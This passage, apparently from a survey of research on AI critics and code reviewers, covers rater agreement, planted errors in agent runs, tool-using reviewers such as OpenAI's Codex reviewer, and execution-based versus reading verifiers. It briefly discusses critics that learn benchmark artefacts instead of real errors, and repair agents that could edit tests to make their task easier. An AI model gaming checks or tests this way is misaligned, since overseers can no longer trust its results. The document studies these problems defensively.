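The number of steps a program takes is only a rough guide to how hard its result is to predict. In one of the cases, the program loops once for each character of its input, and the two inputs have 5 and 1,002 characters. A model that worked through the loop one pass at a time, getting each pass right with probability 0.999, would succeed on the shorter input 99.5% of the time (0.999^5) and on the longer one 37% of the time (0.999^1002). But the longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, and the variables soon settle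 into a regular pattern, so a model that spots the pattern can derive the answer without going through every pass. The 111-step program above could therefore be harder to predict than this one.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results don't isolate the effect of length, because a longer input can also change which parts of the program run and how large the numbers become. They compared Python runs within each kind of task, adjusting for the model and for how much data the program held at its peak. Doubling the number of steps multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11), so the effect could be zero. Adding a third, closely related measure to the analysis raised the estimate to 1.21. They found no consistent link between errors and the number of branches in the source code.

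One group of 30 cases was almost impossible to predict. They all used the same routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and the other settings answered none correctly. One routine can't represent library code in general, but these results show that even a strong model with all the facts can fail badly at prediction.

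Spiess and colleagues measured a run's length by counting the decisions the program makes, such as whether to continue a loop. Average accuracy across their 14 models fell from 59% for runs with at most one decision to 34% for runs with more than 27. Most of these models were small, and Gemini 3 Pro didn't follow the pattern. In *DuET* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had trouble at similar lengths. It could usefully simulate a program for up to about 100 steps, after which its accuracy declined.

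*Debugging code world models* (2026) gives some evidence of how errors arise in long simulations. The researchers had Meta's model track the order of five items through a series of rearrangements, and its accuracy fell sharply as the series grew. But when they supplied the correct command at each step, the model tracked the order reliably. Most of its failures had come from writing down the wrong command, which made every later state wrong.

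Finding a bug takes more than predicting an output, because a critic also has to know what the program should have done. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) comes closer to a critic's task because the models had to decide whether a program could violate a stated property. The untrained model caught 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines, but only 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Its accuracy on programs that satisfied the property stayed fairly stable, so its main problem with longer programs was that it missed bugs.

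The researchers then trained the model on traces of bugs, which record how a program reaches a faulty state. With reasoning turned on, the trained model caught 91.7% of violations in the shortest programs and 57.1% in those of 101 to 200 lines. Training helped most where the original model was weakest, but accuracy still declined with length. On programs of more than 200 lines, the reasoning models often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. This benchmark varies program length but not execution time, and even a very short program can run for a long time.

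Better prediction doesn't necessarily make a model better at fixing software. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta added Python traces to the training of a small model. Its CRUXEval score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real repositories, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. An agent repairing a repository can run the code, which may make prediction less useful there.

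### The theoretical limit

No checker can always tell whether a program will crash. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs it on the program's own code, crashes if the checker predicts that it won't, and exits normally if the checker predicts that it will. The checker would be wrong about this program. The best-known result of this kind is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

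The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. It doesn't determine how often a critic will be right about the programs that people and models actually write. A critic can still be useful if it finds many bugs and reports uncertainty about others. The limit also applies to critics that run code. For example, a critic can't conclude that a program will never stop just because it is still running after an hour.

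Many practical questions are also narrower than the one the theorem covers. For example, whether a program crashes on a given input within a million steps is always decidable, because one can run it for a million steps and check. A model that can't run the program may still get the answer wrong, but not because of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't explain the `random.sample` bug, which is trivial to diagnose once the critic knows the version.

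Performance on ordinary code therefore has to be measured. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) reports that frontier models were competitive with specialised tools at judging whether programs terminate, even though the general problem is undecidable. The programs came from SV-COMP, a software verification competition whose problems resemble natural code more closely than synthetic puzzles do. The researchers argue that the real test is deployment on working codebases, where a tool has to keep handling unfamiliar programs.

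## Rating critiques of work that is too long to check

If raters can't tell a good critique from a bad one, the critic learns to write whatever they guess is good. CriticGPT's contractors already had trouble with forty lines of code. Planting a bug helped because it gave them one question they could answer reliably, but planting a realistic error in a long agent run is much harder.

### What raters could agree on

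McAleese and colleagues had different contractors rate the same critiques and measured how often they agreed. Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. For overall quality, the team checked whether two contractors preferred the same critique in a pair, breaking ties at random. Contractors often disagreed when the code was an ordinary ChatGPT answer with a low rating. They agreed considerably more often when the code had a planted bug whose description they could read.

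Low agreement means that each rating carries little information. Suppose one critique in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Two independent raters who are each right with probability q agree 82% of the time at q = 0.9. At q = 0.6 they agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A majority vote of about 40 raters with q = 0.6 would be right as often as one rater with q = 0.9, but only if the raters' mistakes are independent. If they all favour the more confident critique, they will all be wrong whenever that critique is the worse one.

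A description of the bug raises q because the rater can compare the critique with the description instead of searching the code. The comparison takes about as long for a repository as for a single function. The description probably matters more than the planting, since a natural bug that somebody has already explained can serve the same purpose. The CriticGPT team used such bugs in its tests. Planting a bug does save the work of finding one, because the contractor already knows where it is.

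Critics trained without planted bugs did poorly, which is some evidence that noisier ratings hurt training but doesn't establish it. Removing the planted bugs also removed most of the examples that were certain to contain a severe flaw, so these critics would have had less to learn from even if the ratings had been perfect.

### The cost of a careful check

The contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique, which shows how long it takes to check even a short answer without help. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, typically because the text wasn't in English or the example was broken. So a developer can't count on raters to report that a task is too hard for them to judge.

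People don't seem to spend proportionally longer on longer work. In a controlled study described below, professional developers took an average of 42 minutes to review programs averaging about 250 lines, and they missed about half of the known issues. The graduate students who annotated the much longer runs in LongRCA Bench typically took no longer, and two of them often chose different steps. The comparison is rough because the groups differed in skill and had different tasks, but it suggests that reviewers check longer work less thoroughly instead of taking more time.

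A reference bug doesn't make a critique's other claims faster to check. Suppose a rater compares four critiques of a change to a large repository. Each critique has six comments, and each comment takes 20 minutes to investigate. If no comments overlap, the comparison takes eight hours. A rater with less time has to guess which of the unfamiliar claims are true, so the reward for precision becomes unreliable, though the reward for catching the reference bug still works.

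Some developers avoid ratings by rewarding a critic for outcomes, such as whether a revised program passes its tests. Others pay annotators to mark naturally occurring errors, and the TRAVERSE annotators agreed fairly well once they had a precise definition of a mistake. Planting errors in runs would be a cheaper alternative to annotation if the planted errors were realistic enough.

### Planting an error in a long run

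A contractor can plant a bug in a short program by changing one line and leaving the rest alone. This is harder in an agent's run, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file at step 10, correctly concludes that the project needs Python 3.11, and installs it at step 11. If the contractor edits step 10 so that the agent concludes it needs Python 3.10, step 11 still installs 3.11. A critic could find the planted error by noticing the mismatch, without knowing which version is right.

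To avoid this, the agent has to continue from the altered step with the environment in the same state as in the original run. Three projects do this in different ways.

*Aegis* (2025) starts from successful runs of several cooperating agents. It alters what an agent reads before acting or replaces the agent's correct output with a faulty one, and keeps the new run only if the task fails. *AgenTracer* (2025) also inserts faults into successful runs. Both generate the whole run again, so the steps before the planted error may differ from the original. If the agent makes a mistake in those steps, the label may attribute the failure to the wrong error.

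*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this by exactly replaying the start of a successful run. At a chosen step, an extra instruction in the agent's prompt leads it to make an error, and the agent then continues normally. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs made this way. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model on the data, reports that the runs cover 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error, and that the benchmark includes only errors that turned a success into a failure.

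This filter gives the labels a causal basis that a rater's opinion lacks, since the agent had succeeded without the planted error. But it also removes every mistake that an agent recovers from, and the software agents in TRAVERSE recovered from most of theirs. The successful run may also contain a real mistake that the agent later repaired, and a reward based on the planted error would count a critic as wrong for correctly pointing to it.

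Replaying a run exactly is also difficult, because a saved state can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of an agent benchmark at 24 points and compared restored copies with the original run. The benchmark's tools sometimes fail at random, and a fixed rule, not a language model, chose the actions. The restored copy diverged from the original at 9 of the 24 points with a 5% failure rate, and at 20 points with a 20% rate. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and the copies matched once the researchers saved it too.

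None of the divergences changed the final score, so they may matter little. Still, if a run fails after somebody plants an error, the cause could be a random tool failure rather than the error. A developer can check this by continuing an unaltered copy of the run from the same point, preferably several times. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that none of the earlier methods they examined, including *Who&When Pro*, had a published measurement of how closely its restored runs match the originals.

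AgenTracer also has a method for labeling natural errors. When a run fails without interference, a model that has the correct answer changes individual steps to find one whose correction makes the run succeed. The resulting label doesn't depend on a rater. But the method requires a known answer, and McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because they wanted a method for tasks without one.

### Traces of the planted error

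If planted errors leave recognisable traces, a critic can learn to find the traces instead of the errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested for such traces on the two text-based agent systems in *Who&When Pro* that record the agent's reasoning. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without access to the task or any other step. Given only the reasoning text, it identified the step with the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the other system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, identified the correct step in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

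Some of these errors shouldn't be detectable from one step. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed before finding it, and the mistake is apparent only from an earlier step. The classifier succeeded anyway, giving its largest weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". An agent that follows an instruction to make a mistake may write differently at that step.

The planted errors in the ALFAgent runs leave an even more obvious trace, because the agent's recorded reasoning stops after the error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning with plausible text, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 or 99 points, depending on the training run, and the larger one's by 31 or 36.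 GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points.

This is the clearest evidence that training on planted errors in runs can produce a critic that does well on the benchmark but badly elsewhere. Better replay would remove the gap in the reasoning but not the differences in wording. CriticGPT's contractors seem to have avoided such obvious traces, since small classifiers had trouble recognising their edits.

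How much this matters for natural failures is less certain. AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes both kinds of failure, and Xu and Gao compared how often different methods named the right step.

| Method | Planted errors (108 runs) | Natural failures (55 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, words of one step | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Trained classifier, internal activations of Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% |
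| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The trained classifiers did much worse on natural failures than on planted ones, but the general-purpose models did not. However, all the coding failures in this test are planted and most of the agent-task failures are natural, so the type of task may explain part of the gap. Among the 68 agent-task failures, the word classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. In a larger set of 468 agent-task failures, adding a step's wording to its position and format helped to locate planted errors but not natural ones.

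Planted errors also leave out failures with no turning point, such as the diffuse ones in TRAVERSE, and these can be very common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failed runs in areas such as airline and retail service. After each step, a program checked whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the desired result. The check went from passing to failing in only 66 runs. For example, an agent can fail by giving up while success is still possible.

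Developers can test for some of these problems before training. *CatchBench* (2026) requires that a planted fault match a documented type of agent failure, that altered runs resemble clean ones overall, and that a simple artefact detector can't tell the two apart. People also check a sample to confirm that the planted step is a fault. The ALFAgent data would probably fail the artefact test, because a rule can find the error without using any of the words.

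### Whether critiques help people find serious flaws

A critic could also make up for the raters' limits by helping them check the work, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who wrote 72 reviews of programs 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers planted 48 issues in the programs and asked each developer to review three different programs: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that covered every planted issue, which they presented as machine-written. Eighteen developers completed all three.

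Developers reported an average of 11.8 issues when they started from GPT-4's review and 7.7 when they worked alone. But the extra issues were mostly minor, and in both conditions developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, which other developers rated as the most severe. GPT-4's reviews already named 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they mostly looked at the lines GPT-4 had commented on and found few of the planted issues it had missed.

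The critiques didn't save time either, and reviewers' confidence barely changed. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without help, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete one, although these differences weren't statistically significant. Reviewers had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when all the comments were correct.

The experiment was small, and given its standard errors, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. "Severe" also has a limited meaning here, since most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, and the researchers excluded bugs that crash the program. GPT-4 received a one-sentence prompt, so the result is weak evidence about current review agents.

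McAleese and colleagues got a better result when contractors started from CriticGPT's critique. These contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by removing false claims, and less often by adding new comments.

In both studies, people mainly filtered the critic's comments instead of searching for what it had missed, so the result depends on how the critic compares with the person. Starting from CriticGPT's critique helped the contractors because CriticGPT caught more than they did. GPT-4's reviews helped developers little with serious flaws because the reviews named fewer of the planted issues than developers found alone. The best review agents in CRBugBench catch many bugs that human reviewers missed, so they might help more if the reviewer can tell which of the agents'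 comments are true.

That is harder in a large repository than in a short program. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but the experiment included no deliberately false comments to test whether they would reject them. The CRBugBench paper by Yang and colleagues cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones. Pull requests took longer to close on average, though this kind of comparison can't show that the comments were the cause.

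Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the automated review. This wouldn't save time, but it would preserve the variety in what different reviewers notice. In their experiment, the reviews that developers wrote without help covered 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those that started from GPT-4's reviews. Raters who all start from the same critique may therefore agree more often because they looked at the same lines, without their ratings being any more accurate.

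## Critics that search the repository and run code

Tools can help a critic find errors that aren't apparent from the text it was given, and can help other people check its claims faster. For example, if a critic claims that requests now time out after 30 milliseconds, a rater has to investigate the claim, but if the critic also supplies a failing test, the rater can just run it. However, language models often write tests that are wrong.

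### CRITIC, an early version

Before CriticGPT, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave language models a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. A model wrote an answer, checked it with the tool, wrote a critique and revised the answer, repeating the check, critique and revision if necessary. The models had no special training for this, only a few worked examples in the prompt.

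The researchers also ran the loop without tools, so the model had to produce its own evidence on factual questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, ChatGPT's F1 score rose from 42.8 to 52.9 with the search engine and to 46.1 without it. (F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.) An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 4.4 points with the search engine and none without it.

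The interpreter mattered less in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. When Gou and colleagues let the loop revise only the wrong answers, accuracy reached 83.9%, which suggests that in normal use the loop made some correct answers wrong.

### One review from start to finish

Take the change to `timing.py` that made `elapsed` return milliseconds, and suppose that the check in `retry.py` sits in a function called `check_timeout`. A critic with a copy of the repository could review the change like this:

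1. It reads the diff and notes that the function has kept its name but changed its unit.
2. It searches the repository for `elapsed(` and finds the call in `retry.py`, which the diff doesn't show.
3. It forms a hypothesis specific enough to test: a request that has been running for two seconds used to be fine and now raises a `TimeoutError`.
4. It writes a test and runs it on the code from before and after the change.
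5. It reports the bug if the results support the hypothesis. Otherwise it drops the claim or looks further.

The test can be very short:

```python
def test_two_second_request():
    start = time.monotonic() - 2
    check_timeout(start)
```

The first line of the function sets the start time to two seconds ago. Before the change, `elapsed` returns about 2, which is below the limit of 30, so the test passes. After the change it returns about 2,000, and the test fails.

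Running the test on both versions matters because a failure on the new code alone could have several causes.

| Before the change | After the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The change broke the behaviour that the test checks |
| Fails | Fails | The bug is older than the change, or the test is broken |
| Passes | Passes | The hypothesis was wrong, or the test misses the bug |
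| Fails | Passes | The change fixed something |

The critic might also suspect that the timer goes wrong when somebody resets the computer's clock. It looks up `time.monotonic`, finds that resetting the clock doesn't affect it, and drops the claim. A critic that couldn't look this up might have reported the nonexistent bug.

A critic that can search the repository doesn't need to see all of the work at once. It can find dispersed errors like this one and look up some missing facts, such as a configuration file's requirement for Python 3.11. If it can also run code, it no longer has to simulate long executions step by step. Running the program from the earlier example shows the crash at 27 without the critic having to work through the 111 steps.

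Searching the repository and running code do little to help a critic find every error in a piece of work, since it can confirm one bug and stop. If an agent's run failed because of many weak decisions, there may be no single claim to test.

Current review agents mostly read code rather than run it. In CRBugBench, even the best model that Yang and colleagues tested ran code in fewer than one in ten turns.

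### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

OpenAI trained a tool-using critic as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Trębacz and colleagues described this critic in December 2025, and they regard CriticGPT as a design for simpler tasks. All the figures they give come from OpenAI itself.

Experienced software engineers judged comments from three set-ups on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 with only the diff found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A version of GPT-5 trained specifically for code review made even fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

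OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A reviewer with tools may also do more work on each change, and the extra work can help by itself. For example, in the CR-Bench study, Pereira and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 12.8% of compatibility bugs in a single attempt and 43.6% when it criticised and revised its own review.

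The engineers' judgments were probably noisy too. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was right. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that it was correct.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. On pull requests by people, 53% of comments led to a change.

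These figures are hard to interpret as measures of accuracy. A comment can be wrong, so 36% isn't the share of pull requests with bugs. The 46% isn't the reviewer's precision either, because an author may ignore a correct comment about something minor or change the code in response to a wrong one. The difference between 46% and 53% could be due to differences in the authors as much as in the comments.

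Trębacz and colleagues also measured a new reviewer's recall while varying how much it could think before answering. They tested it on issues in OpenAI's codebase that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. More thinking mainly reduced false alarms. This supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it, since a reviewer needs only one good objection to reject a change.

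However, recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. The post suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. Another possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so a misunderstanding that causes a bug could also keep the reviewer from noticing it. The test covers only issues that an earlier reviewer had found, so it may overstate recall on bugs in general.

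### When a comment is worth making

Developers tend to ignore or switch off a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct). C_saved is the cost a correct comment saves, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one.

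Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment that is 70% likely to be right is then worth

0.7 × 60 − 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 34 minutes

A comment that is 10% likely to be right is worth

0.1 × 60 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 minutes

The critic should therefore make the first comment and leave out the second. With these figures, it should report anything that is more than about 21% likely to be right. But a trivial comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because it might take 5 minutes to check and save only 2.

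The threshold depends heavily on how long a comment takes to check. If checking takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises from 21% to 43%. If it takes an hour, as in Trębacz's experience, a comment that is certain to be right only breaks even. A test that the developer can run in a minute makes more comments worth reporting, provided they can also see that the test is sensible.

Running a test also helps the critic decide whether to report a claim. Suppose the critic is 40% sure of a bug, and reporting it without a test is worth 13 minutes on average. It has a test that fails 90% of the time if the bug is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the test fails, the probability of a bug rises to 86%, and the comment is worth 45 minutes. If the test passes, the probability falls to 7%, and the critic drops the claim. Running the test first therefore raises the average value from 13 minutes to about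 19.

A weaker test might fail 50% of the time if the bug is real and 30% if it isn't. The probability that the bug is real would then be 53% if the test fails and 32% if it passes. Both are above the 21% threshold, so the critic would report the bug either way.

### Why training needs a different critic

A developer could also use a critic to check a coding model's work during training, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same critic for both jobs. During training, no person has to read each comment, so false alarms do less harm and catching more errors matters more. If checking takes no time and a false alarm is as bad as losing 2 minutes, the comment with a 10% chance of being right has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 2 = 4.2 minutes, so the critic should now report it.

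During training, the critic can also see exactly what the task required, whereas a deployed reviewer has to guess what the developer wanted, often from an incomplete description.

False alarms still matter in training. A coding model that learns from an oversensitive critic may become too cautious, or write in a style that the critic happens to favour. These habits could make its code harder for people to review. OpenAI therefore treats reviewing code for people as a separate training task.

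### ExecCritic: learning to write useful tests

Running code helps a critic little if it writes poor tests. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write tests, which serve as the critique, and another to fix bugs using the results.

They separated writing the fix from writing the test because an agent that does both can make the same mistake in each. One of their examples comes from Django, a Python web framework. A function had to check the type of an argument called `real_apps`, and the first fix began with `if real_apps:`. Python treats an empty list as false, so an empty list skipped the check. An agent that had overlooked this case would probably have left it out of its test as well, and the wrong fix would have passed.

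The test agent sees only the issue description and the faulty repository. In the Django case, its test required an error for an empty list, so the first fix failed it. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None:`, and the new version passed.

A program called the harness runs each test on the faulty code and accepts the test only if it fails. The harness then freezes the test so the repair agent can't make its task easier by editing it. The repair agent can revise its fix up to five times.

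To train the test agent, the researchers ran each of its tests on the faulty code, a reference fix and up to eight other attempted fixes that the project's official tests had already labelled correct or incorrect. The reward also depends on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct fixes that pass the new test and the share of incorrect fixes that fail it.

| Result of the new test | Reward |
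|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| Passes on the faulty code, or fails on the reference fix | 0 |
| Right on both, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right on both, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just below 1 | 0.5 |
| Right on both, with balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

For example, if a test passes both of two correct fixes but rejects only three of six incorrect ones, its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. It earns 0.2, because it still lets half of the incorrect fixes through. (The researchers also halve the reward of runs that take many more steps than the shortest one.)

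The reward doesn't depend on a rater's judgment, so it avoids the problem of people preferring a confident critique to a correct one. It does require a reference fix and official tests for every training task, though the agent needs neither once it is trained.

Both agents use Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model. At first, its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix for 22.2% of issues. The share rose to 39.6% after the model imitated 5,000 runs by a stronger model, and to 62.2% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without this training.

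The next table gives the share of issues that the repair agent fixed on SWE-bench Verified, depending on where its tests came from.

| Source of the tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained test agent made both the trained and untrained repair agents worse, so running code can hurt performance when the tests are bad. With the test and repair agents both trained, the system fixed 11.4 percentage points more issues than the untrained repair agent did alone. Training the repair agent accounted for 7.1 points, and feedback from the trained test agent added the other 4.3. This comparison doesn't adjust for the extra computation the full system uses.

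The benefit was much smaller on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues. GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its score there from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model's tests covered too little. Each generated test concentrates on one behaviour, but a fix for the median SWE-bench Pro issue must make three failing official tests pass, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified.

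The test agent was trained only on Python projects. Its success rate was about the same on Rust (66.7%) and C++ (58.3%) as on Python, but it was 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

### Running code or only reading it

A verifier is a model or program that outputs a verdict or score on a piece of work, with or without a written critique. When the work is code, some verifiers run it and others only read it.

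Judging what a program did should be easier than judging what it might do. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) supports this for security problems. GPT-5.2 judged records of program runs with 87.99% accuracy, compared with 61.16% for source code. But the two tasks aren't equivalent, because the judge of a run only has to decide whether that run broke a security requirement, and another part of the system has to find an attack that reveals the weakness.

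In two studies of repository repair, however, reading worked better than running tests. In both, a coding model made many attempts at each issue and a verifier chose one.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read the full record of an attempt and estimate the probability that it had solved the issue. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) had an agent explore the repository and write a checklist for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. Another model then marks each item as met or not, and the score is the met items' share of the total weight.

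The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved. In the first two rows, the test-based method is the better of the two that the researchers compared.

| Study | Coding model | One attempt | Chosen by generated tests | Chosen by reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues, 32 attempts | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| Shum and colleagues, 32 attempts | Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% |
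| Raghavendra and colleagues, 16 attempts | Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 16 attempts | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |

Much of the difference probably comes from bad tests. In *REAgent* (2026), only 12.97% of the tests that models wrote from a plain prompt were correct. A more elaborate method raised this to between 23.44% and 46.41%. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes two further problems. Tests can't separate attempts that pass the same number of them, so a single test can divide 16 attempts into at most two groups. A few tests are also "toxic", meaning they pass incorrect fixes and fail correct ones.

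These studies show that reading can beat weak tests, but not that it beats running code in general. In the rubric study, choosing with the official tests would have solved 51.4% and 65.6% of issues, well above the checklist's scores. The SWE-RM verifier also depends on execution indirectly, because researchers trained it on attempts they had labelled by running tests.

Critics that read code instead of running it make their own kinds of errors. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports that a verifier sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, and guessed how a library behaved from the names of its functions. One would expect these errors when a fact needed for the verdict is missing or the computation is long.

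The two approaches work better together. Shum and colleagues used different verifiers as the reward for training a coding agent. The agent solved 51.8% of issues when the reward came only from tests, and 54.8% when it combined tests with the reading verifier. With only the reading verifier, the agent improved quickly at first but ended up worse than with the combination. Raghavendra and colleagues also got better results from combining tests and checklists than from either alone.

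A verifier that is good at choosing the best attempt may still give poor rewards. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that chose almost equally well, but training was stable with one and collapsed with the other. The second verifier separated correct and incorrect attempts less clearly, and its probabilities were less reliable. Unreliable probabilities would also undermine OpenAI's rule for comments. A critic that is 70% confident in claims that are right only 10% of the time will make comments it should leave out.

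Searching the repository helps even when the critic doesn't run anything. When the checklist's author could read only the issue description, the share of issues solved fell by 4.0 points for one coding model and 1.4 for the other. *Dockerless* (2026) builds on the same idea with a verifier that explores the repository through tools but needs no environment for running the code, which is useful for projects that are difficult to install.

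There is also some evidence that strong agents can often do without running tests. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that Claude Code's success rate at repairing programs barely changed when the researchers prohibited test runs (63% and 64% in one comparison). But repairing a known bug is different from reviewing a change, because the agent starts with a bug report that roughly describes what is wrong.

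### What running code cannot settle

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three conditions for trusting an automatic check: it must run correctly, represent what the task requires, and resist manipulation by the model being tested. ExecCritic's frozen tests address one kind of manipulation, but the other two conditions are harder to guarantee.

A test reflects its writer's belief about what the program should do, which may be wrong. Requiring the test to fail on the faulty code doesn't rule out this error, because a test that demands the wrong behaviour may fail there too. Some tests can't fail when a value is wrong, because they only print it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes these print statements from assertions, which do fail when a value is wrong. Printing can help an agent understand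 a program, but someone still has to notice that the output is wrong.

A written argument can also look like evidence without being reliable. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether weaker models can review the work of stronger coding agents. Reviewers given structured but unchecked evidence caught more faulty fixes and also rejected more correct ones. Official test results showed that weak reviewers could do well when they had decisive checks. Guo and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is producing equally decisive checks when no official tests exist.

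Even official tests are imperfect. Shum and colleagues note that tests from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at fixes that passed the official tests but scored poorly on the checklist. A language model judged 54% of the checklist's objections useful, mostly because the fix had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for example because they required one particular solution. When a critic disagrees with a passing test, therefore, either one may be wrong.

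A run may also fail because of its environment. If a package is missing from the critic's copy of the project, every test fails, and a careless critic could report this as a bug. Tao and colleagues exclude such runs from training instead of counting them as failures. A critic may also drop a correct claim because the code runs in its own environment but fails in the user's, as in the `random.sample` example. This mistake is harder to notice. Private databases and outside services cause the same problem, since a reviewer usually can't reproduce them.

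Some requirements aren't written down. The two-second test assumes that a two-second request should succeed, which is reasonable given the old limit of 30 seconds, but a developer could have wanted a 30-millisecond limit. The test would fail in either case, so rerunning it wouldn't show which limit the developer intended. In her talk, Trębacz said that the reviewer often lacks both the developer's intentions and the full environment, so it still has to guess. Asking the developer may then be more useful than filing a confident bug report.

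Finally, a tool produces evidence only about the questions that the critic asks. A critic that never searches for `elapsed` won't discover `retry.py`, and running the existing tests for `timing.py` won't reveal the bug. Passing tests may also make the critic stop too early. ExecCritic submits a fix as soon as the fix passes the generated test, although the issue may require behaviour that the test doesn't cover. Trębacz and colleagues worry that developers will make a similar mistake and treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

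## Splitting long work into pieces a critic can check

Even with tools, a critic may have to judge more work at once than it can handle reliably. Another remedy is to split the work into pieces about as long as the critic's training examples, have the critic check each piece, and combine the verdicts. This suits work whose parts are right or wrong independently. But many serious errors in long work depend on several parts at once, and some flawed arguments can be split so that nobody can find the faulty piece.

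### Recursive reward modelling

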